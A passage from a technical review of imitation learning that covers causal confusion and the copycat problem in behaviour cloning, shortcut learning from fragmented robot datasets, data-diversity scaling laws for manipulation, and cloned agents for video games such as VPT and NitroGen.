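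In MountainCar, two statistical tests on the recordings alone fail to identify the previous action as the harmful input. The first measures how much information each input shares with the expert's next action. The previous action shares 0.65 bits and the two true causes share 0.38 and 0.71 bits, so the harmful input predicts better than one of the causes. A more careful test measures how much each input adds once the previous state and action are known. All three add less than 0.03 bits because the past almost completely determines the present, so this test wrongly rules out both true causes.

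The same reversal had already turned up in driving, without anyone attributing it to causal confusion. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results from Wang and colleagues, who trained policies in the video game Grand Theft Auto V with and without a record of the car's own recent positions:

| Input | Perplexity on held-out data | Distance | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With history | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
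| Without history | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better. (It can't normally fall below 1, so these figures are presumably logarithms.) The policy with history predicted the expert better but drove only about half as far as the one without. Its collision count varied widely (±5.72), so that column is weaker evidence than the distance. The policy with history drove worse even though the training data included deliberate disturbances of the expert, the usual guard against drift.

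To fix this, de Haan and colleagues propose finding the true causes by experiment. With $n$ inputs there are $2^n$ possible sets of causes, and they train one network to handle all of them by hiding a random subset of the inputs at each training step and telling the network which ones are missing. They then run the network in the environment with different inputs hidden and use a regression to estimate which inputs raise the score. This method found the right causes within tens of episodes in MountainCar and Hopper.

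The method is harder to apply to images because it needs each input to describe one thing, and a single pixel doesn't. The Atari experiments first compressed each screen into 30 or 50 numbers, which by itself lowered performance somewhat. In Pong, the method then correctly kept the ball and paddles and discarded the printed number. But mixing MountainCar's three inputs together lowered the score after 20 questions to the expert from −140 to −165, where closer to zero is better.

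### The copycat problem

If a driver brakes for 10 frames in every 100, a policy that ignores the road and repeats the driver's last action is wrong only on the first frame of braking and the first frame after it ends, so it matches the driver on 98 frames. A policy that never brakes matches on 90. But when the copying policy controls the car, it repeats its own last action instead of the driver's. If it starts without braking, it will never brake, and so behaves exactly like the policy that matched on 90 frames.

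Wen, Lin and colleagues named this the copycat problem in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020). Driving researchers call one version of it the inertia problem, in which a car stops and doesn't start moving again. Recording more frames per second makes copying the previous action more accurate. At twice the frame rate, the driver brakes on 20 frames in 200 but still changes action only twice, so copying is right 99% of the time.

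*Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) argues that training favours copying the previous action when copying fails on a smaller share of frames than the training error of the policy that would perform best when deployed. That policy rarely has zero error, because images are hard to interpret and demonstrators are inconsistent. If a policy that watches the road matches the driver on 97 frames in 100, and copying matches on 98, copying has the lower training error. The argument is informal, because a third policy might beat both. But copying often comes close to the recorded action. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (Chuang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) examined 100 hours of simulated driving and found that the squared change in action from the previous step was under 0.001 on 69% of steps.

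A policy can learn to copy the previous action even if it isn't given that action, because two consecutive images show how the car moved and therefore roughly what the driver did. To test this, Wen and colleagues trained policies on six simulated robots, giving them the joint positions at the current and previous steps. They also trained a small network to predict each policy's next action from its previous nine. The cloned policies' actions were easier to predict than the experts' on all six robots. In Hopper, the prediction error for the clone was an eighth of that for the expert. One two-legged walker fell over because its right knee kept repeating the same movement and never bent, and some cloned running robots never moved from their starting position.

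Hiding past observations from the policy doesn't always work, because a single snapshot doesn't show how fast anything is moving. On the running robot HalfCheetah, policies that saw only the current joint positions earned a reward of −38, compared with 820 for policies that also saw the previous ones. But the history that shows speed also contains a record of past actions, which harms the policy.

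### Remedies, and how they fare on images

Wen and colleagues tried to remove the record of past actions and keep the rest. The first part of their policy turns the observations into a list of numbers, and the second part turns that list into an action. A third network, the adversary, is trained to predict the previous action from the list, while the first part is trained to make that prediction fail. Removing everything about the previous action would also remove information the policy needs, because the previous action is usually the right next action too. The adversary therefore also receives the correct next action. Information common to both actions then doesn't improve its prediction, so the training doesn't push the policy to discard that information. The method also adds noise to the list and penalizes each extra bit of information in it.

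In Hopper, the mean reward rose from 293 to 1,086, while the expert earned 1,780. On the simulated humanoid, it rose only from 565 to 671, while the expert earned 4,963. A version in Hopper with the adversary but without the noise had more than ten times the held-out prediction error of ordinary cloning, yet earned over twice the reward. As in Pong, the policy with the lower held-out error earned less. However, all six tasks used joint positions, and Wen and colleagues describe the improvement on images as "not significant yet".

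The keyframe method of 2021 changes the loss, not the network. A small network first learns to predict the expert's action from past actions alone. It fails mostly on frames where the expert responded to something, such as a traffic light turning green, and the frames it fails on get more weight when the policy is trained. In the braking example, giving the two frames where the action changes ten times the weight of other frames raises the copying policy's weighted error from 2% to 17%. A policy that responds to the road and makes three mistakes on ordinary frames has a weighted error of 2.5%.

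Wen and colleagues tested this in heavy traffic in CARLA, a driving simulator with realistic images. The table shows the share of routes completed with and without the car's own speed as an input. DAgger had 120,000 extra expert labels.

| Method | Speed given | Speed withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Current image only | 42.7% | 9.2% |
| Image history, ordinary cloning | 33.0% | 25.7% |
| Image history, adversary | 35.7% | 27.4% |
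| Image history, DAgger | 35.2% | 28.3% |
| Image history, keyframe weights | 43.4% | 36.8% |

When the policy knows its speed, keyframe weighting only brings its performance back to that of a policy with no history. Wen and colleagues suggest that speed was most of the useful information in the history in this benchmark. When the policy has to infer its speed from the images, keyframe weighting does about 11 percentage points better than ordinary cloning. If the weights are too large, the car sometimes fails even to stay in its lane. Noisy recordings could also get high weights just because the noise is hard to predict.

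Chuang and colleagues split the network in two instead. One part sees the history but trains to predict only how the action will change from the last step, so the last action itself is of little use to it. The other part sees the current image plus the features that the first part has learned. In heavy traffic in the training town, the number of successful episodes rose from 34.1 with ordinary cloning from history to 52.0, against 41.9 for keyframe weights. In an unfamiliar town it rose from 15.3 to 25.7, while keyframe weights managed 16.3 and the adversarial method 8.3, worse than no remedy. (These are average counts, and the two towns may have had different numbers of episodes.)

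They also tested for copying directly. At moments when the car was moving and the policy had chosen to keep going, they replaced all the past images with the current one, so that the car seemed to be standing still. Ordinary cloning then stopped the car 41% of the time, even though nothing in the scene required it to stop. Keyframe weighting reduced this to 23% and the split network to 16%.

### Causal confusion or covariate shift?

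Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, argue that these failures come from ordinary covariate shift, made worse by feedback from the policy's actions to its inputs, and not from a problem with causation. In their view, the previous state and action in the experiments of de Haan and colleagues influence both the current observation and the expert's choice, but the recordings contain them, so nothing hidden distorts the data. With unlimited data covering every combination of inputs, and a network able to represent the expert, behaviour cloning would learn to ignore the brake light. The recordings in the braking example do contain the evidence for this, because in every 100 frames, one shows a pedestrian with the light off and one shows a clear road with the light on.

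On this account, the policy fails because it has too little data or because its network can't represent the expert's behavior. The errors that remain tend to involve cues that predict the expert's actions well in the recordings but become unreliable once the policy makes mistakes of its own.

The two diagnoses lead to different predictions. If the trouble is causal confusion, an extra input can make a policy worse, and a few well-chosen experiments should identify the input to ignore. If Spencer and colleagues are right, the extra input should become harmless given enough data and a flexible enough network. Their advice depends on the situation:

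- If the network can represent the expert, collect as much data as possible and clone it.
- If it can't, and the expert never visits some of the situations the policy gets into, keep asking the expert what to do there.
- If it can't, but the expert visits every such situation at least occasionally, use a simulator to find out where the policy goes and give the matching demonstrations more weight.

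They call the last case the "Goldilocks" regime and suspect that it is common. If the policy visits no situation more than $C$ times as often as the expert does, ordinary cloning has an extra cost of at most $TCu\varepsilon$, where $T$ is the length of the task, $u$ is the damage from one mistake and $\varepsilon$ is the error rate, as before. With $C=5$, $u=1$, 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, this limit is 0.5, compared with the general limit of 10. Perfect reweighting would remove the factor $C$ and lower the limit to 0.1.

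Several findings favour their diagnosis. In some of the 2019 experiments, policies given the previous action caught up when they had many more demonstrations. Spencer and colleagues report that stronger optimisation and different networks gave reasonable results on tasks where earlier papers had found cloning weak. On the standard version of the two-legged Walker2d, ordinary cloning from 25 demonstrations scored 5,349 against the expert's 5,496. Because cloning already performed so well, they could not show that reweighting helps, and they called for harder benchmarks. In the keyframe experiments with speed withheld, training on the weighted loss produced a lower *unweighted* error on the training data than training on the unweighted loss directly, which suggests that ordinary training had learned the shortcut even though a better fit was available.

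Even if enough data would solve the problem, knowing that one input is misleading can greatly reduce the data needed. When the previous action was added to the inputs in Hopper, DAgger needed tens of thousands of expert labels to match a policy trained without it. With targeted experiments, de Haan and colleagues reached most of that performance in tens of episodes.

There is one case in which both sides agree that data would not be enough: when something missing from the recordings influences them. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, separate two versions. The expert may know something that the recordings omit, and the policy can sometimes infer it from the history. Or noise that nobody sees, such as a gust of wind lasting several steps, may alter both the situation and the recorded action.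 If $h_t$ is the history and $n_t$ is the effect of the noise on the action, behaviour cloning learns

$$\mathbb{E}[a_t\mid h_t]=\pi_h(h_t)+\mathbb{E}[n_t\mid h_t]$$

where $\pi_h$ is the best available imitation of what the expert meant to do. The second term is not zero, because the gust has already left traces in the history. The policy learns to reproduce the wind's push as though the expert had intended it, and more recordings only make it reproduce the push more precisely. Shao and colleagues' remedy relies on older parts of the history, from before the current gust began.

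### Whether scale cures it

If limited data and limited networks cause copying, more data and larger networks should reduce it. Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, tested this with Open P2P, a model that plays 3D video games from the screen.

They began with the brake light in miniature. A small network sees whether there is an obstacle, whether the brake was on a moment ago, and three random numbers. The demonstrations always brake for obstacles and never otherwise, but obstacles last for several frames, so the light is a good predictor too. The measure of success is

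$$c=\log P(\text{brake}\mid\text{obstacle, light off})-\log P(\text{brake}\mid\text{no obstacle, light on})$$

A network that brakes with 90% probability in the first situation and 10% in the second scores 2.2, and one with these probabilities reversed scores −2.2. Networks with more layers learned the right rule faster. A network with no intermediate layer made no progress, although it could have represented the rule perfectly. Such a network can't get stuck at a wrong solution when trained with the usual logarithmic loss, so the result probably reflects slow learning rather than a limit on what the network could eventually learn.

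The full-size test used models with 150 million to 1.2 billion parameters, trained on between 6% and 100% of about 500 million frames of human play. These models receive the true previous actions as input, which made their play more human-like but can also lead them to copy those actions. Yue and colleagues replaced some of the images with images from other scenes in the same game, left the actions unchanged, and measured how much the models' predictions changed. If a model merely continued the previous actions, its predictions would hardly change. The measured change generally increased with model size and the amount of data, except with the smallest dataset, of about 30 million frames.

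So scale seems to reduce one form of copying. But the score only measures whether a policy relies on the images, so a driving policy that relied on the wrong cue, such as the brake light on the dashboard, would still do well. The score also kept rising after the models had begun to overfit and their predictions on new recordings were getting worse. Because the replacement images came from the same game, the test can't show which visual cues would still work in another game.

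### A shortcut that data does not remove

Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, published in November, describe a case in which they say "no amount of data removes" the shortcut. They wanted to correct a large robot model on site without retraining it. When the robot goes wrong, an operator takes over, and a small second network learns a correction to add to the large model's action. Its training target is

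$$\Delta^{*}=a_{\text{human}}-a_{\text{base}}$$

where $a_{\text{base}}$ is what the large model wanted to do. It seems natural to give the small network $a_{\text{base}}$ as an input, since that is what it has to correct.

Suppose the large model's action would move the gripper 12 millimetres and the operator moves the gripper 10. The small network's target is the difference, −2. It can produce the −12 part by copying the large model's action from its input and reversing the sign, which leaves it to predict the 10, the operator's entire movement. When its output is added to the large model's action, the two 12s cancel. Guo and colleagues prove that, if the small network can represent any function of its inputs, learning the correction is the same problem as learning the whole task from scratch. The small network then has to solve that problem from a few takeovers, in situations where the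 much larger model failed.

Their solution is to withhold the large model's action and tell the small network only how big a step the model intended. They compared the versions in a simulated task of placing a soft pad on a target:

| Version | Success | Coverage of the target |
|---|---|---|
| Large model alone | 57.5% | 39.3% |
| With learned correction | 95.0% | 80.4% |
| Correction also sees the large model's action | 40.0% | 50.9% |

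When the action was restored as an input, the gripper often hovered over the target, making small movements back and forth until time ran out. This version had a lower success rate than no correction but better coverage, so the claim that the extra input does harm is less secure than the finding that removing it helps. The number of trials was also small.

This result is consistent with the findings on scale. The equivalence holds for any amount of data, but the damage comes from having to learn the whole task from a few hours of corrections. With enough takeovers and a large enough network, a policy learned from scratch would work well. Unlike the brake light, $a_{\text{base}}$ is part of the training target by construction, so it predicts that part perfectly in any room. Collecting more varied scenes would therefore not expose it as a false cue, but removing one input fixed the problem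 immediately.

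## Why variety in the demonstrations can matter more than their number

Some false cues look reliable only because the demonstrations leave out the cases where they fail. If each task is always recorded from its own camera position, the position predicts the task perfectly, and a policy can use it instead of the instruction to determine which task to perform. Adding more recordings from the same positions will never reveal the mistake.

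### Two cameras, two tasks

Suppose a lab records a robot arm at two benches, each with the same spoon, towel, cup and basket. At the first bench the camera stands on the left and the instruction is always to put the spoon on the towel. At the second, the camera stands on the right and the instruction is always to put the cup in the basket. The lab makes 500 demonstrations at each. At least two policies fit all 1,000 of them:

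| Situation | Recorded? | Policy that follows the instruction | Policy that goes by the camera position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left camera, spoon instruction | Yes | Moves the spoon | Moves the spoon |
| Right camera, cup instruction | Yes | Moves the cup | Moves the cup |
| Left camera, cup instruction | No | Moves the cup | Moves the spoon |

The two policies have the same training loss and the same error on held-out recordings from the two benches. They also do equally well in closed-loop tests there, unlike the brake-light policy, which fails as soon as it drives. They differ only where the lab has no data. This problem is called underdetermination, meaning that the demonstrations don't determine which of the policies training will produce. Another 10,000 demonstrations of the same two kinds wouldn't change that. Spencer and colleagues argued that enough data eliminates a shortcut, but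 they assumed data covering every combination of inputs, and here half the combinations are missing.

A single recording from the left camera with the cup instruction would distinguish the two policies only weakly. The policy that relies on the camera would be wrong on one demonstration in 1,001, and a large network could memorise that exception.

Real robot data is somewhat like this. *LangForce* (2026) describes a model trained on two large collections of robot recordings without ever seeing the instructions. Its training loss was 0.13, against 0.08 for a model that did see them, so the images alone were enough to predict much of what the robot would do next. In a simulator that looked different, the model without instructions succeeded almost 0% of the time. That failure is weaker evidence than the loss, because a model that can't see the instruction may also fail by attempting the wrong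 task.

### Diversity and fragmentation

Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, found the two-bench problem in policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, a pool of more than a million robot recordings from many labs. In a simulator, they told three such policies to put a spoon on a towel. All three consistently went to pick up a Coke can instead. The spoon task comes from one lab's recordings and the can task from another's. Because the pool was so large, Xing and colleagues suspected that the problem came from how it was put together.

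To measure this, they took the first image of each recording and used two pretrained vision networks to turn it into a list of numbers, scaled to length 1. The diversity of a sub-dataset $D$ is then

$$S_{\text{diversity}}=\frac{1}{\mathbb{E}_{x,y\sim D}\big[e^{-t\lVert x-y\rVert^{2}}\big]}$$

where $x$ and $y$ are the lists for two recordings drawn at random from $D$, and $t$ sets how close two images must be to count as alike. If all the images are identical, the score is 1. If one pair in ten is nearly identical and the rest are far apart, it is about 10. *Disparity* uses the same formula with the two recordings drawn from different sub-datasets. A pool with low diversity inside its parts and high disparity between them is *fragmented*, like a set of small islands.

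All 27 sub-datasets examined were much less diverse than the datasets used to train vision models. Even DROID, a robot dataset designed for variety, scored several orders of magnitude lower, although the exponential in the formula inflates such ratios. Open X-Embodiment had higher disparity than the vision datasets only when $t$ was large, so that the measure counted only close matches. This is because robot scenes are mostly tabletops in rooms, which look broadly alike, but scenes from different labs are hardly ever near-duplicates.

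The theoretical argument concerns how much an irrelevant factor $v$, such as the camera position, reveals about a relevant one $u$, such as the task. Take two equally large sub-datasets that share no cameras and no tasks, and suppose that within each one the camera and the task vary independently. Then

$$\bar I(u,v)=\frac{2I(u,v)}{H(u)+H(v)}=\frac{4}{C+4}$$

Here $I$ is the number of bits of information that the camera position gives about the task. $H$ is entropy, the average number of bits needed to specify a factor, and $C$ is the sum of the entropies of both factors within both sub-datasets. With one camera position and one task per bench, $C=0$ and the result is 1, meaning that the camera position fully determines the task. If each bench instead has four camera positions and four tasks, with every combination equally common, each entropy is 2 bits, so $C=8$ and the result falls to one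 third. The camera position still identifies the bench, but four tasks remain possible, and only the instruction specifies which one.

Sharing cameras or tasks between the benches also helps. Xing and colleagues give the limit

$$\bar I(u,v)\le 1-\frac{C}{C+(4-K)}$$

where $K$ runs from 0, when the benches share nothing, to 4, when every camera and task occurs at both. With $K=4$ the camera should reveal nothing. But this fails if a shared value is common at one bench and rare at the other. Suppose the first bench uses the left camera 90% of the time and the spoon task 90% of the time, independently, and the second uses each 10% of the time. Everything is shared, so $K=4$, yet someone who sees the left camera and guesses the spoon task will be right 82% of the time. A token amount of overlap is not enough.

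The formulas show that a shortcut exists, but not that a network will learn it. Xing and colleagues suggest that networks tend to learn the cue that varies most between sub-datasets. In Open X-Embodiment, the images differ far more than the instructions, which are mostly variations on picking, placing, opening and closing.

### What broke the link

Xing and colleagues tested this in the LIBERO simulator with pairs of sub-datasets. Each sub-dataset had its own range of camera positions and its own object positions, and they swapped these pairings at test time. One of the three policies they used was π0, a *vision-language-action model* (a model pretrained on images and text and then trained to output actions). π0 had also learned from a large amount of robot data, but it still picked up the shortcut during fine-tuning. Widening each range of camera positions, or moving the two ranges closer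 together, weakened the shortcut in all three policies and raised success in the swapped tests from zero. More object positions helped the two policies that received instructions but not the third, which received only images.

More variety can also lower performance. When the number of camera positions rose from 2 to 10, one policy's success in the swapped tests dropped to zero. Each task had its own position, which split the data into ten separate subsets.

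On a real arm with two cameras, Xing and colleagues fine-tuned π0 on one task per camera, much like the two benches, and then tried two changes to the data:

| Training data | Degree of shortcut use, judged by people | Success with camera and task swapped |
|---|---|---|
| One task per camera | 0.6 | 20% |
| Plus a third object, recorded from both cameras | 0 | 75% |
| Plus images redrawn from the other camera's viewpoint | 0.15 | 55% |

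The result with the third object is more interesting because the new recordings still did not include the missing combinations, such as the first camera with the second task. But each camera now came with two possible tasks, so the policy could no longer infer the task from the camera alone. A lab can therefore stop a policy from relying on a shortcut without recording every combination, which would soon become impossible as the number of factors grows.

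These small experiments don't show which cues the big policies rely on, and Xing and colleagues had not tried redrawing images across all of Open X-Embodiment. *OXE-AugE* (2025) has since done something similar at large scale, replacing the robot in the recordings with other models of robot so that the arm's appearance varies too.

### More levels against more play

The Procgen games allow a cleaner comparison of variety with quantity because their supply of levels is practically unlimited. *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mediratta, You and colleagues, 2024) used all 16 games. Its demonstrators were agents trained by reinforcement learning, and its standard dataset had a million steps of play from 200 levels of each game.

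They first compared behaviour cloning with offline reinforcement learning, which also learns from fixed recordings but uses the recorded rewards to favour the better actions. When the data covered many levels, behaviour cloning did better on both familiar and new levels. This held even when half of the data came from a demonstrator that scored half as well as the expert, where using the rewards might be expected to help. When they trained and tested on a single level with this mixed data, offline reinforcement learning did as well or better, as earlier research had found. None of these methods matched agents that had practised in the games themselves.

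They then varied one quantity at a time. With the data fixed at a million steps, they raised the number of levels from 200 to 100,000, which cut the average from 5,000 steps per level to 10. Scores on the training levels hardly changed, while scores on new levels rose substantially. With the number of levels fixed at 200, they raised the data from one million steps to ten million. Scores rose slightly on both kinds of level and the gap between them stayed about the same. (In driving, Codevilla and colleagues even saw performance fall as the data grew.)

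In the first comparison, each demonstrator had practised on as many levels as it supplied data for, so an expert that had practised on 100,000 levels may have had fewer habits suited only to particular levels. Some of the improvement could therefore come from copying a better demonstrator. The results also cover only new levels, not new games.

Mediratta and colleagues also tested policies trained on human demonstrations in WebShop, a simulated online shop with over a million products, where the policy must find an item matching a written description. Behaviour cloning again had the best score and success rate on new descriptions. Longer training improved performance on the training descriptions but eventually worsened it on new ones.

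### A maze benchmark

New levels are a good test only if they differ enough from the old ones. Gavenski and Rodrigues (2025), in *Quantifying Generalisation in Imitation Learning*, showed that in some standard tests the conditions barely differ from those in training. In MountainCar, they recorded one successful sequence of actions and replayed it blindly from 100 different starts. The replay averaged −104.87, better than the −110 needed to count as solving the task. In Hopper, a program that looked up the most similar recorded state and copied the expert's action from it scored 3,530, compared with 3,536 for the expert.

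Their alternative, Labyrinth, is a grid maze that the policy sees from above. The software checks that no maze appears in both the training and test sets. A researcher can change the walls and keep the start and goal, or move the start and goal and keep the walls, which helps show what a policy can't handle. The software also has the best action for every tile, so it can check individual decisions as well as whether the policy reached the goal. Variants add a key and a door, thin ice, or a restricted view.

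The main experiment used 100 training mazes of five by five tiles, with the start always at the lower left and the goal at the upper right. Behaviour cloning reached the goal in 37% of the training mazes and 2% of the test mazes. Five other imitation methods reached it in at most 5% of the test mazes. Part of the problem was too little training. With ten times as much, behaviour cloning reached the goal in 100% of the training mazes and 34% of the test mazes, and a stronger image network raised the test result to 53%.

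That still leaves a gap of 47 percentage points. A policy that had learned to search for a path would solve every maze, so the 100 training mazes must also fit some other rule that works in only about half of other mazes. Gavenski and Rodrigues did not vary the number of training mazes, so their results don't show how many would be needed to exclude that rule.

### Scaling laws for robot data

*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2024) measured how much variety is enough for robots. People carried hand-held grippers with cameras to 32 places and recorded two tasks: pouring from a bottle into a mug, then setting the bottle on a coaster; and putting a computer mouse on its pad. Policies trained on these recordings then controlled a robot arm in eight new places. A tester who didn't know which policy was running gave each step 0 to 3 points,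 and the final score is a fraction of the maximum.

The table uses their raw scores to compare policies trained on about 450 demonstrations each, collected in different numbers of places. Each place had its own object, and the test objects were new as well.

| Places, each with its own object | Demonstrations per place | Pouring | Mouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | about 110 | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| 8 | about 55 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
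| 16 | about 28 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| 32 | about 14 | 0.77 | 0.85 |

Spreading the same number of demonstrations across eight times as many places more than doubled the mouse score. When Lin and colleagues then increased the number of demonstrations about eightfold, by using all they had from 32 places, the scores rose to 0.88 and 0.92.

Using all the data from each place, they fitted a *power law*, in which the shortfall from a perfect score falls by the same proportion each time the variety doubles:

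$$1-\text{score}=\beta X^{-\alpha}$$

| What $X$ counts | Pouring | Mouse |
|---|---|---|
| Objects, all in one place | $0.83\,X^{-0.70}$ | $0.83\,X^{-0.70}$ |
| Places, all with one object | $1.18\,X^{-0.84}$ | $0.83\,X^{-0.47}$ |
| Places, each with its own object | $1.07\,X^{-0.58}$ | $1.26\,X^{-0.68}$ |

An exponent of 0.68 means that doubling $X$ removes about 38% of the shortfall. Doubling $X$ also doubles the number of demonstrations, so these formulas, unlike the table above, don't isolate the effect of variety. The number of demonstrations alone followed no clear power law. With 64 objects in 16 places, scores were slightly lower with 6,400 demonstrations than with 800 (0.73 versus 0.78 for pouring, and 0.63 versus 0.66 for the mouse). Scores generally stopped improving at about 50 demonstrations per place.

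Lin and colleagues used the last formula to predict that a score of 0.99 on the mouse task would take demonstrations from 1,191 places. That is a long way to extrapolate from six data points, and the formula doesn't fit them especially well. Going from 16 places to 32 cut the shortfall from 0.21 to 0.08, a fall of 62%, while the formula gives 38%. For a single place, the formula gives a shortfall of 1.26, which is impossible.

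Their practical advice has better support. They recommend collecting 50 demonstrations in each of about 32 places, with a different object in each place. Four people collected this much data in one afternoon for two further tasks, folding towels and unplugging chargers. The policies for all four tasks succeeded between 85% and 92.5% of the time with new objects in eight new places. But each policy had only five trials per place, and in one place the pouring policy succeeded just twice.

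### How far the relation holds

Lin and colleagues fitted the power law on two tasks, with one kind of gripper and new objects of a familiar type. They used the towel and charger tasks to test only their data-collection recipe, not the power law. The result also depended on starting from a vision network pretrained on ordinary images. With the same pouring data, a network of the same size without pretraining scored 0.03, compared with 0.90 for the pretrained one.

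Later work supports the general point that varied scenes help more than it supports any particular exponent. In *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025) pretrained a large robot model on three different tenths of a dataset of over a million recordings, then fine-tuned each version on the same four tasks. The version pretrained on a few scenes scored 0.33, and the version pretrained on the tasks most relevant to the test scored 0.36. The version pretrained on a random tenth of every task scored 0.46, even though fewer of its recordings showed the skills the test required. *EgoVerse* (2026), which uses video filmed from people's own viewpoint, also found that scene variety was the most reliable source of improvement when the hours of data were fixed. However, it measured errors on recordings, which Lin and colleagues had found to be an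 unreliable guide to performance on a robot. In one of their comparisons, the policy with the lower error scored 0.72 on the robot, while the policy with the higher error scored 0.90.

Other studies found that variety in places and variety in objects contribute separately. *Simulation-Driven Imitation Learning for Biosignals-Free Shared-Autonomy Prosthetic Grasping* (2026) reports that, in simulated grasping with a prosthetic hand, adding rooms and objects together helped more than adding either alone, with diminishing returns after about 75 objects. *Choose What to Manipulate* (2026) applies Lin and colleagues' framework to four tasks in which the robot must pick out one object among several, such as the right drink on a shelf.

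Performance can also improve very slowly as training environments are added. In *Invariance Co-training for Robot Visual Generalization* (2025), the success rate after the camera angle changed rose from 27% with 100 training environments to 43% with 10,000. Coping with changes in lighting and clutter seemed to take fewer environments.

Variety in how people perform the task can help or hurt. Shi and colleagues found that operators working at different speeds made the data harder to learn from, and that correcting for speed improved performance by 15%, the same gain as from using 2.5 times the pretraining data. *Geometric Entropy* (2026) found that varied paths through the same task help up to a point and then hurt. With few demonstrations, a policy needs some variation to learn how to recover from unfamiliar starting positions. Many demonstrations already cover those positions, so further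 variation mostly makes the right action ambiguous.

In a fixed setting that demands precision, the number of demonstrations matters again. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Precision*, trained a simulated arm to put a peg in a hole, and here the failure rate did follow a power law in the number of demonstrations. With 10 millimetres of clearance, doubling the demonstrations removed about 39% of failures. With 4 millimetres it removed about 12%. The number needed for a given success rate, $N$, fitted

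$$\log N=\frac{m}{P-c}+n$$

where $P$ is the clearance, $m$ and $n$ are fitted constants, and $c$ is a limit that the system can't get below, about 2.35 millimetres in this case. As the clearance approaches $c$, the required number of demonstrations grows without bound. Some of the values of $N$ behind the fit are themselves extrapolations, so the formula is less certain than the trend. Adding a camera on the robot's wrist, or using a better demonstrator, lowered the limit.

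Gao and colleagues note in their *Physical AI* survey that controlled studies of this kind remain rare in robotics. Power laws are often found, but *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models* found that their coefficients depend heavily on the task and the network, even for the training loss. A lab that wants to know how many kitchens its robot needs will probably have to measure for itself how performance changes as kitchens are added.

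## Video games, from one title to many

A new Procgen level keeps the same controls, rules and visual style, but a different commercial game can change all three. The button that makes a character jump in one game may open a menu in another, and a mouse movement that turns the camera ten degrees in one may turn it forty in the other. For years, most researchers who trained game agents by imitation avoided this problem by building a separate agent for each game.

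### One agent per game

In *Benchmarking End-to-End Behavioural Cloning on Video Games*, Kanervisto, Pussinen and Hautamäki (2020) cloned human play in twelve games, six of them released after 2010. Their agents learned the basic rules and controls but played worse than people, partly because of a delay in the recordings. A person presses a button a fraction of a second after the event that prompted it, so the recording pairs the press with a later image. Each agent was trained on only one game, so the study doesn't measure transfer between games.

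OpenAI's Minecraft agent VPT, which Baker and colleagues described in *Video PreTraining* (2022), learned from far more play. Minecraft video is plentiful online, but most of it doesn't show which keys the player pressed. OpenAI paid people to play while software logged their keys, then used the logs to train a second network that predicts each key press from the frames before and after it. This is easier than choosing an action, because the later frames show the result. The second network then labelled about 70,000 hours of video for behaviour cloning. The cloned agent could fell trees and craft simple items. After further training with reinforcement learning, it sometimes made diamond tools, which can take a skilled player more than 20 minutes.

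VPT works only in Minecraft. Its labelling network learned only how Minecraft's screen responds to key presses, so a second game would need new logs and a new labelling network. Even within Minecraft, it could do few tasks reliably. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Game-TARS*, tested it on more than 800 short tasks, and it completed 6.0% of those involving exploration and objects, 3.6% of those involving combat and 0.8% of those involving menus. VPT takes no written instructions, so it could complete a task only by chance. But STEVE-1, a model based on VPT that does take instructions, completed only 8.0%, 3.9% and 3.2% of the same three groups.

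### A thousand games from public videos

In *NitroGen*, Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) found a source of labelled recordings that covers many games. Some players publish videos with a small picture of a gamepad in a corner of the screen, and its buttons light up as the player presses them. Magne and colleagues collected 71,000 hours of such video and trained a network to identify the player's inputs from the picture. On recordings with known inputs, the network identified 96% of button states correctly and accounted for 84% of the variation in joystick positions. The researchers then discarded stretches in which the player was idle more than half the time, because a policy trained on all the video did nothing too often. About 40,000 hours remained, from 818 creators and more than 1,000 games.

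Magne and colleagues blanked out the on-screen gamepad in the training images because the policy could have learned to rely on it, as a driving policy can learn to rely on a brake light. The gamepad shows exactly the action that the policy has to predict, but it is missing when the policy plays on its own.

The resulting policy, NitroGen, takes a single frame as input and outputs a chunk of 16 gamepad actions. Adding earlier frames brought no benefit. The output format, a list of buttons and two joysticks, is the same for every game, but the buttons do different things in different games, so the policy has to infer from the image whether a given button jumps or attacks.

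Magne and colleagues first tested NitroGen, without tuning it to any game, on 30 tasks in 10 commercial games. They made five attempts at each task and had people judge the results. The game paused while the policy computed its next actions. NitroGen completed a fair share of the tasks, in games including both side-scrolling platformers and 3D action games. It did about as well in worlds that a program generates afresh each time as in fixed worlds that it might have memorised. The test did not exclude these games from the training videos, so this is evidence only that NitroGen copes with new layouts, the second of the four degrees of novelty.

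In a second experiment, Magne and colleagues did hold out a game. They trained NitroGen on everything except that game, then fine-tuned it on recordings of the game. For comparison, they trained an identical network from scratch on the same recordings with the same amount of computing. They did this for two games, a 3D action role-playing game and a roguelike (a game of generated levels) seen from above at an angle.

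| Held-out game | Tasks | Relative improvement over training from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Roguelike | Average over different amounts of data | 10% |
| Action role-playing game | Average over different amounts of data | 25% |
| Action role-playing game, 30 hours of data | Combat | 52% |
| Action role-playing game, 30 hours of data | Navigation | 25% |
| Action role-playing game, 30 hours of data | Specific to the game | 5% |

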